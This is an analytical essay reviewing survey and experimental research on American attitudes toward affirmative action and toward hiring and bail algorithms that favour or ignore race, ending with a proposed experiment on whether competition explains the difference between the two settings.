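People may also picture different policies when they hear "affirmative action". Kravitz, Klineberg and colleagues (2000), in *Attitudes toward affirmative action*, studied beliefs about affirmative action in the workplace. Opponents were more likely to believe that it involved preferential hiring and setting jobs aside, and to expect it to hurt company performance. People may oppose affirmative action because they think it is a strong policy, or those who already dislike it may describe it in the harshest terms.

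### Choosing between two candidates

Polls ask people to state a rule, but people might not follow it when they make a decision. For *Interracial cooperation in the United States*, researchers from Gallup and the think tank Brookings asked 4,883 US adults to imagine hiring someone to renovate their home or to help develop health-care software. Each person compared seven pairs of candidates. For every pair, they saw five facts from a list of ten that included race, education, experience and interview performance.

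The researchers used these people's choices, rather than a direct question, to infer whether they preferred Black or white candidates. They classed 85% of people as race-neutral, 10% as favouring Black candidates and 5% as favouring white ones. Race explained 4% to 5% of the variation in people's preferences, while qualifications such as interview quality and recommendations explained 30% to 44%.

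The 85% figure probably overstates how many people ignore race. "Race-neutral" here means that a person's choices showed no statistically significant preference, and seven choices are too few to detect a mild one. Someone who used race only to break ties would probably count as neutral. With so few choices, some people would also seem to have a preference by chance. Only 5% of the invited households took part.

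Still, twice as many people leaned towards Black candidates as towards white ones, which chance alone would not explain. Among people who weren't Black, this preference was more common in Democrats and in those who thought discrimination had particularly harmed Black people. Some employers may therefore give Black candidates a slight advantage without any formal policy, although survey respondents face no consequences for their choices.

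### Outreach, tie-breakers and bonuses

Affirmative action plans differ in how much weight they give to group membership. In outreach, an employer advertises in places that few of its applicants come from, then picks the best applicants as before. With a tie-breaker, the employer considers group membership only when two applicants are equally qualified. A stronger plan lets the employer pass over a better-qualified applicant.

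In the earlier example with ten interviews, the applicants who scored 76 and 75 got interviews only because of the five-point bonus, so a tie-breaker would not have helped them.

*Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment* (Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 35 years of research on opinions of affirmative action plans. *Meritocracy and opposition to affirmative action* reports that five studies published between 1985 and 1995 consistently found that people judged a plan more negatively the less weight it gave to merit and the more it gave to group membership.

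The same paper sets out two explanations for this pattern. People may object to strong plans because they think jobs should go to the most qualified. Or they may object because they don't want more members of the group hired, and use merit as an excuse. The two are hard to separate because giving more weight to group membership usually means both relying less on qualifications and hiring more members of the group. But outreach could bring in as many members of the group as a bonus does without changing how the employer ranks applicants. If people accepted outreach and rejected the bonus, that would suggest they really care about merit.

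The Pew results weakly support this, because most people wanted employers to promote diversity but not to consider race in hiring. However, people can easily support diversity when a question doesn't mention what achieving it would take.

The affirmative hiring algorithm in the paired experiments most resembles a tie-breaker, because it favours marginalized groups among applicants with similar qualifications. But similar qualifications need not be equal. If the employer treats applicants within five points of each other as similar, the applicants with 76 and 75 can get the last two interviews instead of those with 79 and 78, as they did with the bonus. Participants could therefore have pictured either a tie-breaker or a bonus.

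The GSS question is also vague because it doesn't mention qualifications. Some of the 72% who opposed preference may have imagined employers hiring people who were clearly less qualified. That might help explain why participants in the paired experiments supported the affirmative hiring algorithm nearly as much as one they knew little about, even though most Americans oppose preferential hiring.

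### Who is in favour?

In Gallup's 2021 poll, 57% of white adults, 69% of Black adults and 79% of Hispanic adults supported affirmative action for racial minorities. More women than men supported programs for women (72% to 61%). Kravitz and colleagues found that political conservatism was among the traits most strongly associated with opposition to affirmative action.

Morgan (2022) analysed General Social Survey data from 2006 to 2020 and found that white Americans' support for measures to make up for inequality between Black and white people rose substantially. Younger generations replacing older ones could not account for all of the increase.

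It is hard to tell whether opinion has changed since June 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions. Axios' *Majority of U.S. adults say they view affirmative action ban favorably* (2024) reports that 68% of adults viewed the decision favourably in a Gallup poll that autumn. A slight majority of Black Americans also supported it, although The 19th (2024) reports that 56% of Black adults aged 40 and over thought the end of race-conscious admissions was mostly a bad thing, compared with 38% of those under 40.

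That poll was about universities, and its result may not reflect a change in public opinion. In 2016, 70% of Americans had already told Gallup that universities should admit students solely on merit, even if few minority students got in.

The GSS question about women gives a better before-and-after comparison for jobs. Agreement that employers should make special efforts fell from about 64% in 2022 to 60% in 2024, but the ruling may not have caused the drop. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the share who neither agreed nor disagreed jumped from 10% in 2018 to 25% in 2021, when online responses first appear in the data.

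No poll seems to have asked about preferential hiring since the federal government issued orders against diversity programs in 2025. But fewer Americans now say that Black people face high levels of discrimination, the problem that preferential hiring would address. The share fell from 60% in 2021 to 45% in a summer 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, according to PBS's *Americans' views on racial discrimination have shifted substantially in 4 years*.

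### What applicants think of a screening algorithm

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, asked full-time workers in the United States to imagine looking for a new job. Each read a job posting with a notice saying that algorithms helped to screen applicants and that these algorithms were inclusive and fair with respect to race, gender, age and other legally protected characteristics.

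A control group read only this notice. Three other groups each read one of these additions:

- **Group-blind:** the algorithms don't consider these characteristics, so they treat applicants equally.
- **Equal rates:** the algorithms check for disparities so that, for example, Black and white applicants have similar chances of an interview.
- **Equal rates among the qualified:** the same, but only for applicants who are qualified for the job.

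Participants thought the group-blind approach was the most procedurally fair of the three. The researchers had argued in earlier work that it would seem the least fair, because it does least to remove barriers for disadvantaged groups. The table shows participants' average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Notice | Fair procedure | Fair outcomes | Interest in applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 3.57 | 3.57 | 2.97 |
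| Control | 3.35 | 3.37 | 2.86 |
| Equal rates | 3.31 | 3.31 | 2.76 |
| Equal rates among the qualified | 3.39 | 3.39 | 2.81 |

With about 140 people in each group, the group-blind algorithm's higher rating for procedural fairness is statistically significant against the control (z is about 2.6) and the equal-rates algorithm (3.0), and just significant against the third (2.0). The differences in people's interest in applying are not statistically significant. An employer that promises a group-blind algorithm may therefore seem fairer without getting many more applications.

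Morse and colleagues also report that people rated the algorithm with equal rates among the qualified as less fair than the control. But its average scores were slightly higher than the control's on both fairness measures in the table. The problem seems to be that the regression's coding scheme, as described, compares each group with the average of all four groups, while the researchers interpret the results as comparisons with the control. The study is therefore not good evidence that promising equal rates makes an algorithm seem less fair than promising nothing specific.

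Another figure in the paper, probably a misprint, could mislead in the other direction. On a separate measure of overall fairness, the paper lists the same average, 3.66, for the equal-rates algorithm and the group-blind one. The equal-rates figure doesn't fit the average the researchers give for the whole sample, but about 3.38 would.

People also had trouble telling some of the notices apart. Those who read about equal rates were not significantly more likely than the control group to say that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes, perhaps because the control notice promised fairness and many people assumed that this included equal outcomes. People did distinguish the equal-rates notice from the blindness notice, so the comparison between those two is more trustworthy.

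The group-blind notice seemed to appeal more to women and non-binary people than to men, but the researchers didn't test whether the two groups differed. Men make up 47% of the sample in one table and 53% in another, so the labels for the two groups may be reversed.

Neither equal-rates notice said that the algorithm would favour anyone. Similar interview rates require no preference if Black and white applicants have similar scores. If one group scores lower on average, the algorithm has to give that group some advantage, but a reader could easily miss this.

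That may be why the group-blind algorithm beat the equal-rates algorithm on procedural fairness by only about a third of the typical spread in ratings. In the paired hiring experiment, the equal-treatment algorithm beat the affirmative one by about three-quarters of the typical spread. The scales and samples differed, but people may object less to an algorithm that promises similar results than to one that openly puts some groups first.

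The group-blind notice also combined two promises, to ignore people's characteristics and to treat applicants equally, so we can't tell which one people liked. As the Wisconsin risk tools show, it is possible to keep one without keeping the other.

### Is it unfair to use what people can't change?

People might object to considering race in hiring because nobody chooses their race, or because race has nothing to do with the job. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues found more support for the second objection.

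In a pilot survey, 50 Americans answered questions about an algorithm for hiring people to label photographs. They rated about 14 facts about a worker, including race, age, eyesight and parents' income, on how relevant each was, how much control the worker had over it and how fair it was to use. The more relevant people considered a fact, the fairer they thought it was to use. Once relevance was taken into account, control made essentially no difference to the fairness ratings.

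The main experiment left out race and gender to avoid legal complications, so it can't directly show what people think of using them in hiring. It did include other traits people can't choose. The researchers described three algorithms for hiring people to identify dog breeds. The first used only a worker's performance on a test, the second added age and eyesight, and the third added the parents' jobs and income. Each was more accurate than the one before.

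The researchers asked 114 people, who generally recommended the more accurate of two algorithms. They rated the third algorithm as the fairest, even though parents' income has no obvious connection with dogs. They seem to have considered the higher accuracy reason enough to use it.

Another 1,404 people applied for the work and believed that one of the algorithms had decided whether to hire them, though the researchers had decided at random. Those who got the job didn't much care which algorithm had chosen them, but those who were turned down were more satisfied with the algorithms that used traits applicants couldn't control, provided they had seen how accurate each algorithm was.

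But applicants sometimes objected when a trait counted against them. People with poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower on a five-point scale than other applicants, but people whose parents had low incomes gave about the same ratings as everyone else. This matters for polls on affirmative action, because most respondents aren't applying for the job. A person who loses an interview to a preference may feel more strongly than one who only hears about the policy, although the job in this experiment paid just 50 cents.

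If people care mainly about relevance, their view of a preference should depend on the reason for it. An employer whose scores underrate a group could argue that the preference corrects the scores, which is the argument that persuaded many people to accept race-conscious bail tools. An employer that wants to make up for past discrimination can't use this argument, because it isn't claiming that group membership helps predict how well a person will do the job.

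### If a recruiter gave the same preference

None of these hiring experiments compared a preference from an algorithm with the same preference from a person. Morse and colleagues suggest adding human screening to future experiments, and expect people to prefer it. They cite a 2020 study in which people thought it procedurally unfair for algorithms to make personnel decisions, because an algorithm can't judge a person as a whole. They also cite a 2018 study in which people trusted humans more than algorithms with tasks that needed human skills, but trusted both equally with mechanical tasks.

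The polls could still be a good guide even if people dislike algorithms in general. Suppose people rate a recruiter 4.5 out of 6 for treating applicants equally and 3.5 for favouring a marginalized group, and rate an algorithm 4 and 3 for the same two policies. The algorithm gets a lower rating for both policies, but favouring the group lowers the rating by one point in each case. The polls would mislead only if the drop were different for the algorithm, for example if it got 2 instead of 3 for favouring the group.

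People might object either more or less to a group preference when an algorithm applies it than when a recruiter does. In their experiment on systemic injustice, Lima and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often consider algorithms fairer than humans because they think a machine can't be prejudiced. Someone who expects an algorithm to be impartial might be especially annoyed if it favours a group. But the same person might suspect a recruiter of personal bias and accept the preference more readily from a machine. An algorithm also applies its preference to every applicant, while a recruiter might do so only occasionally.

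The injustice experiment provides weak evidence that people compare algorithms with the humans they would replace. Participants read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the fairness of its results at −1.41 on average. Half of them had first read that companies had long refused to hire Black applicants and favoured white ones.

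Reading this lowered white participants' ratings by about 0.27 points and raised other participants' ratings by 0.39, from about −1.56 to −1.17. The researchers suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may make algorithms look more objective. But they didn't ask what participants thought of a human recruiter, and telling people that the algorithm learned from past human decisions didn't change the ratings overall.

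If the suggestion is right, people's opinions of an affirmative algorithm could depend on what kind of recruiter they imagine in its place. They might see the algorithm as a remedy if they picture a prejudiced recruiter, but as the only source of bias if they picture a fair one.

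## Does competition explain the difference?

No study seems to have tested whether competition makes people more willing to accept an affirmative algorithm. There are equally sensible arguments that it should increase or reduce acceptance, but the results of the closest experiments lean towards a reduction.

### Giving places back

In discussing their results, Lima and colleagues briefly suggest that, because hiring is competitive, liberal participants recognised that some groups deserve priority after a history of discrimination. They don't explain why competition would lead people to that view, but it is easy to think of a reason.

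Suppose an employer hires ten people a year. For decades it has given nine of the jobs to white applicants, when equal treatment would have given them seven. Each year, two jobs that would have gone to Black applicants went to white applicants instead. If the employer now gives Black applicants some priority, it moves jobs back to the group that lost them. Bail involves no such transfer, because when a court unfairly jailed a Black defendant, it didn't release a white one as a result. No other defendant gained anything that could now be given back.

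The claim about bail is the weak point. A court that jailed people unfairly owes them redress even if nobody else gained, just as a driver who dents a parked car owes the owner a repair. Leniency might even be easier to justify in bail, because it doesn't put other defendants at a disadvantage. Competition therefore matters only to people who see past discrimination as a transfer from one group to another rather than simply as a harm.

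The argument also treats the debt as something one whole group owes another. The white applicant rejected this year may have been a child when the employer was favouring white people, and the Black applicant who benefits may never have lost a job to discrimination. Someone who thinks only about individuals won't find the argument persuasive. That may be why Lima and colleagues mention liberals in particular, although their data don't show that the setting affected liberals more than conservatives.

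### Breaking a tie

A preference can also seem acceptable in a competition because somebody has to lose. If two equal applicants want the last job, the employer must reject one of them, and the history of their groups is at least a reason for choosing. The rejected applicant loses only the 50% chance he would have had in a coin toss. A court with no limit on releases doesn't have to choose between two equal defendants, because it can release both.

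People can accept this tie-breaker argument without thinking that one group took places from the other, but it justifies less than the giving-back argument. If one applicant scores 79 and the other 76, the giving-back argument might give the employer a reason to choose the applicant with 76, but the tie-breaker argument doesn't, because there is no tie.

The arguments for compensation and for tie-breaking also depend on competition at different times. Compensation may be owed for past competition, but tie-breaking requires competition now. Suppose an employer once had too few jobs for its qualified applicants and gave most of the jobs to white applicants, but now hires everyone who qualifies. It may still owe something to the group that lost out, but it no longer has to choose between equally qualified applicants.

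If people accepted any group preference more readily when some applicants must be rejected, they should also be a little more tolerant of an algorithm that favours privileged groups in hiring. The paired experiments show no sign of this, since the discriminatory algorithm did no better against the control in hiring than in bail. For scarcity to explain the difference, its effect would have to depend on a group's history.

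A lottery is the neutral way to break a tie, but Americans may not like lotteries much. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of US parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. Parents thought an algorithm that predicted which students were at risk was fairer than counsellors' judgment, parents' requests or fixed rules. A lottery compared especially badly with the algorithm.

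Parents generally wanted tutoring to go to the students who needed it most, and a lottery picks students regardless of need. The same parents might not mind a coin toss between two students with equal need. But if people want scarce places to be given out for a reason, past discrimination could be one.

### When people can see who loses

Competition also creates losers whom people can identify, unlike the future victims of released defendants. People may feel more sympathy for someone they can identify than for someone unknown, which would make a preference harder to accept in hiring.

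*Affirmative action and other group tradeoff policies* (2014) reports five experiments. The researchers compared support for hypothetical affirmative action procedures that did the same overall harm and good but differed in how identifiable the losers were. People supported a procedure less when they could identify who would lose. This also happened with similar procedures unrelated to civil rights, so attitudes to race can't fully explain it.

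Applied to algorithms, this result predicts a bigger penalty for group preference in hiring than in bail, the reverse of what Lima and colleagues found. But the result doesn't test competition directly, because somebody lost out under every procedure. The hiring vignette also didn't mention anyone who missed an interview, so participants may not have pictured anyone losing out.

Lowery, Unzueta and colleagues found that white people's support for affirmative action depended on how they expected it to affect other white people. In one experiment, varying the procedure changed support because it changed the expected effect on white people, not because it changed the expected effect on minorities.

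In two more experiments, white people who identified more strongly with their race were less supportive of the policy when they thought about white losses. Racial identity did not predict their attitudes when they thought about Black gains, or when the researchers told them that the policy wouldn't affect white people.

In the paired experiments, the gap between white and non-white participants' ratings of the affirmative algorithm was, if anything, larger in bail than in hiring. If competition draws attention to white people's losses, the gap should have been larger in hiring. The comparison with Lowery and colleagues' work is loose, because they studied differences among white people, not between white people and others. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that white participants saw a threat to their group in hiring but not in bail.

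### Expecting harm where there is none

Perhaps white participants saw group-conscious algorithms as a threat in both bail and hiring. *If you rise, I fall* (Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo, 2022) found in nine studies with 4,197 people that members of advantaged groups often expect equality to harm them when it doesn't.

In one study, 594 white Americans read about gaps between a group they belonged to and a disadvantaged group, such as the gap in mortgage lending between white and Latino homebuyers. Some then read a proposal to lend more to Latino buyers without changing the total for white buyers. They rated how such proposals would affect their own group's chances, from −3 (greatly harm) to 3 (greatly improve), and the average was −0.50. Others read proposals to give the disadvantaged group less, again with no change for their own group, and gave an average of 0.47.

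The correct answer was supposedly 0, but this is debatable because, for example, Latino buyers with new mortgages might outbid white buyers for the same houses. Brown and colleagues invented a game to rule out such side effects.

Researchers told 496 people that a personality test had placed them on a team called the Rattlers, which had been getting more bonuses than the other team, the Eagles (126 against 79). Some considered a plan to give the Rattlers 5 more bonuses and the Eagles 50 more. The plan improved their own chances of a bonus, but on average they thought it would reduce them (−1.00). Others considered a plan to take 5 bonuses from the Rattlers and 50 from the Eagles, and on average they thought it would improve their chances (0.71).

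The players' votes helped decide how many bonuses the researchers paid. Even so, 46% voted for the plan that would help them and 42% for the plan that would hurt them, a difference that could be due to chance.

A white participant reading about an affirmative bail algorithm could make the same mistake and assume that more white defendants will go to jail. The participant would then see bail as competitive, whatever the court's actual rule, and the absence of real competition would explain little about the ratings.

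Brown and colleagues also varied scarcity directly by telling some of 393 white participants that the resources for a proposal were limited and others that there was far more than enough. Participants rated the equality proposals at −0.32 on average, and the regression results suggest that the information about resources changed this rating by only about 0.05 points.

A more specific description made a large difference. Another 399 people read about proposals to give a disadvantaged group more. In the mortgage example, some read that the proposal would leave some white applicants without a loan, and others read that anyone who wanted a loan could get one. The average rating was −1.06 when some members of the advantaged group would go without and −0.12 when nobody would.

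Brown and colleagues emphasise that even −0.12 is below zero. The size of the change matters more for the competition hypothesis. People mostly stopped expecting harm once they knew that everyone could have a loan. Hearing that there was plenty of money did not have this effect, perhaps because it did not tell them who would get the money.

These ratings measure expected harm, not approval, although people who expect more harm are often less likely to approve. The researchers surveyed 821 white and Asian voters in California about Proposition 16, a 2020 ballot measure to lift the state's ban on affirmative action in public employment and university admissions. For each point lower that voters rated the measure's expected effect on their own group, their odds of opposing it were 1.93 times as high.

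But approval can change without a clear change in expected harm. In another version of the team game, 66% of players voted for a plan that gave the Eagles more bonuses and took none from the Rattlers. When other players saw the same plan next to one that took bonuses from the Rattlers, 87% voted for it. The two sets of players did not differ significantly in how much harm they expected from the plan. An experiment on competition therefore has to measure both what people would accept and who they think will lose.

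### Zero-sum beliefs about society

A zero-sum belief holds that one group's gain must be another group's loss. Holding that belief about society is different from facing a decision in which someone has to lose. Applicants for a single job are competing even if they all think the economy can make everyone richer. A court with plenty of empty jail beds, however, doesn't have to release one defendant to detain another, even if the person asked about it thinks that all of life is a struggle between groups.

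Michael Norton and Samuel Sommers's *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing* (2011) is a well-known study of such beliefs. It surveyed 208 Black and 209 white Americans, according to Tufts Now's *Whites Believe They Are Victims of Racism More Often Than Blacks* (2011). Respondents rated how much bias each race had faced in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. White respondents who perceived a larger fall in bias against Black people tended to perceive a larger rise in bias against white people, a pattern that did not appear among Black respondents.

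For the 2000s, white respondents rated anti-white bias more than a point higher than anti-Black bias on a 10-point scale, according to Live Science's *Whites Say They, Not Blacks, Are Racism Victims*. Only 11% of white respondents said that white people were "very much" targets of discrimination. A later study, *White (but Not Black) Americans Continue to See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game*, again found that white Americans saw racism as zero-sum, but only the conservatives among them thought that white people were losing.

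Someone who sees racism as zero-sum would probably regard an affirmative algorithm as another form of anti-white bias. But a much larger survey found that people who think in zero-sum terms tend to favour affirmative action more.

For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how strongly people agreed with four statements. One said that ethnic groups usually get richer at one another's expense, and the others were about non-citizens, trade between countries and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (correlations of 0.29 to 0.57), so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

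Chinoy and colleagues also built an index of racial attitudes from 0 to 1. Among white people with similar incomes, education and party affiliation, those at the top of the zero-sum index scored about 0.16 higher on the racial attitudes index than those at the bottom. The difference among Black people was about 0.09. They describe this as a link with support for affirmative action, but the racial attitudes index also reflects awareness of discrimination.

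Some of the link comes from overlap between the questions, because the zero-sum index includes a question about ethnic groups. Without that question, the difference among white people fell to about 0.10, which is still clearly above zero.

Their explanation resembles the giving-back argument. If people think one group became rich at another's expense, they may want the government to repair the damage. They may also think the richer group got its money unfairly and has less right to keep it. Self-interest can't easily explain the result, because the link was stronger among white people, who would not benefit from affirmative action for Black people.

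The apparent conflict with Norton and Sommers disappears once we distinguish past losses from future ones. People who think in zero-sum terms have a reason to give something back if they believe that white people's past gains came at Black people's expense, but a reason to resist if they believe that Black people's future gains will come at white people's expense.

The California survey seems to have captured both kinds of thinking. Voters who expected Proposition 16 to harm their own group supported it less. But among voters with similar expectations and politics, those who believed more strongly that society is zero-sum supported it more. Brown and colleagues include this result in a table but don't discuss it.

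A general zero-sum belief can't by itself explain why people judge hiring and bail differently, because they hold the same belief whichever vignette they read. The belief would have to affect their judgment more in one setting than in the other. For example, people might think of past transfers between groups when they read about a job competition but not when they read about a bail hearing. The paired experiments didn't measure zero-sum beliefs, so they can't show whether this happened.

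### Changing scarcity and nothing else

To find out whether competition matters, researchers need to vary it while keeping the decision the same. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, but they were studying when people care about interpretability, the ability to understand how an AI reaches its decisions.

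The researchers first asked people about a wide range of uses for AI and found that they cared more about interpretability when the AI was handing out something scarce. However, almost all the decisions that involved scarcity also had high stakes, and none had low stakes, so the researchers couldn't tell whether scarcity or high stakes explained the difference. Comparing hiring with bail creates a similar problem.

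Nussberger and colleagues wrote four versions of each of five decisions, including hiring, vaccination and seats for standby passengers, varying the stakes and the scarcity. In the vaccine example, the flu could be mild or deadly, and vaccines could be plentiful or very limited. For every version, 84 people rated how important interpretability was. Scarcity raised their ratings by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and high stakes raised them by 0.85. Scarcity had about the same effect at both levels of stakes.

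The researchers then asked people to trade interpretability against accuracy. People tended to prefer accuracy, and scarcity strengthened that preference. The effect of scarcity was small (0.09 standard deviations) when each person saw every version and tiny (0.03) when 1,344 people each saw one. In a further experiment, the researchers stopped mentioning that supplies could be scarce or plentiful, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

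All of these experiments measured how much people valued interpretability, not whether they would accept a preference for some groups, so they can't confirm or refute the competition hypothesis. They do show that researchers can vary scarcity within hiring. They also suggest that people pay little attention to scarcity unless the description makes it prominent, which may be one reason it made almost no difference to the choices of Mourali and colleagues' participants.

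### How much of the hypothesis survives?

The competition hypothesis fits one of the paired results well. The affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory one was larger in hiring than in bail. We would expect this if competition gave people a reason to favour groups that had lost places in the past, but not groups that had gained them.

Competition explains less well why the gap between the affirmative and equal-treatment algorithms is larger in bail than in hiring. The gap seems to be larger partly because people view equal treatment more favorably in bail, and neither the giving-back argument nor the tie-breaker argument explains why people would value equal treatment more when nobody is competing.

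Evidence from outside the paired experiments doesn't settle the matter. Chinoy and colleagues make it plausible that some people want to reverse past transfers between groups, but they measured a general outlook. In experiments, support for affirmative action fell when there were identifiable losers, which competition tends to create. Competition could therefore both raise and lower support, leaving little net change. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference between hiring and bail, and may even have made that difference smaller.

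### An experiment with four cells

A better experiment would cross the setting with capacity and randomly assign people to one of four cells:

- **Hiring, fixed places:** the employer has ten jobs and always fills them.
- **Hiring, no limit:** the employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff.
- **Bail, fixed places:** the jail is always full, so releasing one defendant means jailing another.
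- **Bail, no limit:** the jail has empty beds, and the court releases everyone below a risk limit.

In each cell, half the participants would read about an affirmative algorithm and half about an equal-treatment one. The penalty for group preference, P, would be the equal-treatment algorithm's average fairness rating minus the affirmative algorithm's.

If participants in the paired experiments pictured a fixed number of places in hiring and no limit in bail, those experiments covered only two of the four cells. The difference between them combines two effects:

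P(bail, no limit) − P(hiring, fixed) = [P(bail, no limit) − P(bail, fixed)] + [P(bail, fixed) − P(hiring, fixed)]

The left side is 1.99 − 1.22 = 0.77. On the right, the first bracketed term is the effect of removing competition from bail, and the rest is the effect of moving from hiring to bail while keeping competition the same. We can estimate the sum of these two effects from the paired experiments, but not each effect separately.

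The table shows the penalty each explanation predicts in each cell. The last row assumes, for illustration, that competition adds 0.30 points to the penalty.

| Explanation | Hiring, fixed | Hiring, no limit | Bail, fixed | Bail, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition makes preference easier to accept | 1.22 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Something else about the setting matters | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
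| Each accounts for half | 1.22 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.99 |
| Competition makes preference harder to accept, but the setting matters more | 1.22 | 0.92 | 2.29 | 1.99 |

The two outer columns are the same for every explanation because those numbers come from the paired experiments. Only the two middle columns can distinguish the explanations. If identifiable losers were the only feature of the setting that mattered, the penalty would be higher in both cells with fixed places, which would contradict the paired results.

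The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If ratings vary about as much as they did in the paired experiments, roughly 550 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average competition effect of 0.77 points across the two settings. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 2,200.

The giving-back and tie-breaker arguments both predict the numbers in the top row. To distinguish them, the researchers could tell some participants that the favoured person scores exactly the same as the person who loses, and others that the favoured person scores slightly worse. If people accept the preference only when the scores are equal, that would support the tie-breaker argument.

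The researchers could also vary past competition by describing an employer that had too few jobs for decades but now hires everyone who qualifies. If the giving-back argument is right, people should still see a reason to favour the group that lost jobs. In the main experiment, the researchers should tell participants that capacity has never changed, so that past and present competition match.

Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the description of the limit should also say that one person's place means another person goes without, not just that places are scarce. After giving their ratings, participants should say whether they thought anyone would lose out. If many people in the no-limit cells expected a loser anyway, a null result would show only that the description had not stopped them from seeing a competition.

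In the bail scenario, an affirmative algorithm also adds more expected crimes when the jail has empty beds than when it is full, so a larger acceptance penalty in the no-limit condition could come from fear of crime rather than the lack of competition. The researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the expected number of crimes the same in both bail conditions, for example by saying that the court pays for closer supervision of the extra people it releases.

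## What else separates bail from hiring in people's minds?

A court differs from an employer in ways that might matter more to people than competition does, but any explanation has to fit the results of the paired experiments. The affirmative algorithm's fairness rating, measured relative to the equal-treatment algorithm's, was 0.77 points lower in bail than in hiring. The discriminatory algorithm's was only 0.12 points lower, which could easily be chance (z is about 0.5). People judging bail therefore seem to have been stricter only about preference for marginalized groups, not about group preference in general.

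### Responsibility for crime

Lima and colleagues suggest that affirmative algorithms seem less justifiable in bail than in hiring because committing a crime depends more on a person's own decisions. Someone who thinks this way may feel that a defendant deserves his risk score, but that a job applicant with a thin résumé may never have had the chance to build a better one.

If that is right, people should care more about personal control when they judge bail than when they judge hiring. They should also blame the people arrested for racial gaps in arrests more than they blame workers for racial gaps in employment.

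People seem to hold defendants to account mainly for their own adult conduct. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked about the inputs to COMPAS, 94% of the online workers they surveyed thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history, but only 26% thought the same of family and friends' criminal history. In the earlier survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, almost everyone accepted the use of prior offences, but fewer accepted the use of juvenile felonies (74%) or juvenile misdemeanours (65%).

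But people may also think that a cousin's arrest or a teenage shoplifting charge predicts less. The COMPAS survey separated control from relevance by asking whether a person could change each fact "by making a choice or decision". Each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of calling the input fair by 1.18, while each extra point of relevance multiplied them by 2.47. One point of relevance therefore had a larger effect than five points of control.

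Control may matter slightly more in bail than in hiring. Estornell and colleagues found that it made essentially no difference in hiring, but their pilot survey was small and asked different questions. Albach found that people gave control and the other properties similar weight in six domains, which did not include hiring.

*Racial Attributions in the Justice System and Support for Punitive Crime Policies* (Peffley, Hurwitz and Mondak, 2017) also provides evidence on how people explain the racial gap in punishment. It uses a 2012 YouGov survey of 1,204 white, Black and Latino residents of Washington State. YouGov told respondents that Black people are more often arrested and imprisoned than white people, then asked how far each of four explanations accounted for this. Two of the explanations were biased police and biased courts. The other two were that Black people are "more aggressive by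 nature" or "just more likely to commit crimes".

Black respondents gave discrimination much more weight than white respondents did, with Latinos in between. The groups differed less on the explanations that blamed Black people. Agreement with one kind of explanation was only weakly correlated with agreement with the other, at −0.27 among white respondents and close to zero among the rest. So a person can believe both that Black people commit more crime and that the courts are biased against them. Such a person might want a court to correct inflated scores but not to be lenient.

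The scale probably overstates how many people blame character, because someone could agree that Black people are "more likely to commit crimes" but think poverty is the reason.

Many Americans hold workers responsible too. The General Social Survey's *racdif4* question asks whether Black people have worse jobs, income and housing because most of them lack the motivation or willpower to pull themselves out of poverty. By unweighted counts, 66% of those who answered yes or no said yes in 1977, and 30% did in 2024. Respondents could accept more than one explanation. In 2018, 36% blamed a lack of motivation, 45% discrimination and 50% a lack of access to education, according to AP-NORC's *Changing Attitudes about Racial Inequality*.

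Responsibility could explain the difference between bail and hiring only if people blamed Black people even more for the arrest gap than for the jobs gap. No study seems to have measured blame for both gaps among the same people on the same scale. Responsibility also gives people no obvious reason to object less to the discriminatory algorithm, which releases one defendant but not another with a similar record.

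An experiment could test whether responsibility matters by varying what the bail score depends on. Some participants would read about a score based on the defendant's own offences, and others about one based on his neighbourhood and his relatives' arrests. If responsibility matters, participants should object less to an affirmative adjustment of the second score, because the defendant didn't choose those things.

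### Danger to the public

People might resist an affirmative bail algorithm because they expect it to release more dangerous people, and a released defendant can hurt a stranger. By contrast, Lima and colleagues point out that a bad hire mostly costs the company money and keeps a better applicant from getting the job.

The paired experiments offer a rough check because the fairness question, unlike the support question, left out victims. Worries about victims should therefore lower support ratings more than fairness ratings. Relative to the equal-treatment algorithm, the affirmative algorithm did worse in bail by almost exactly the same amount on both measures. Relative to the control, the drop was larger for support, but neither figure is precise enough to support a firm conclusion.

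The public also tolerates a fair amount of risk. Scurich and Krauss asked Californians how likely a defendant could be to miss court or commit a new crime and still count as "low risk", meaning that he should be released. The median answer was 33%, according to Palo Alto University. The median for "high risk", meaning that he should stay in jail, was 60%, though answers varied widely.

These limits imply how bad people think detention is. By the reasoning of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a person who insists on jail only when the risk of failure reaches 60% treats a detention as about as bad as 0.6 failures, where a failure is either a missed hearing or a new crime. People would presumably set a lower limit for new crimes alone, so we can't compare these figures directly with the 30% limit in the earlier example.

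Still, across a wide middle range of risk, the typical respondent would neither call the defendant low-risk nor insist on detaining him. A court could release defendants from one group at up to 40% risk and from another at up to 50% without freeing anyone whom that respondent would definitely jail. The survey didn't ask whether people would accept different limits for different groups. But if they refused even within this range, the amount of risk could hardly be their only reason.

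(The Californians also cared relatively little about whether jails were overcrowded, which suggests that they weren't thinking of defendants as competitors for space.)

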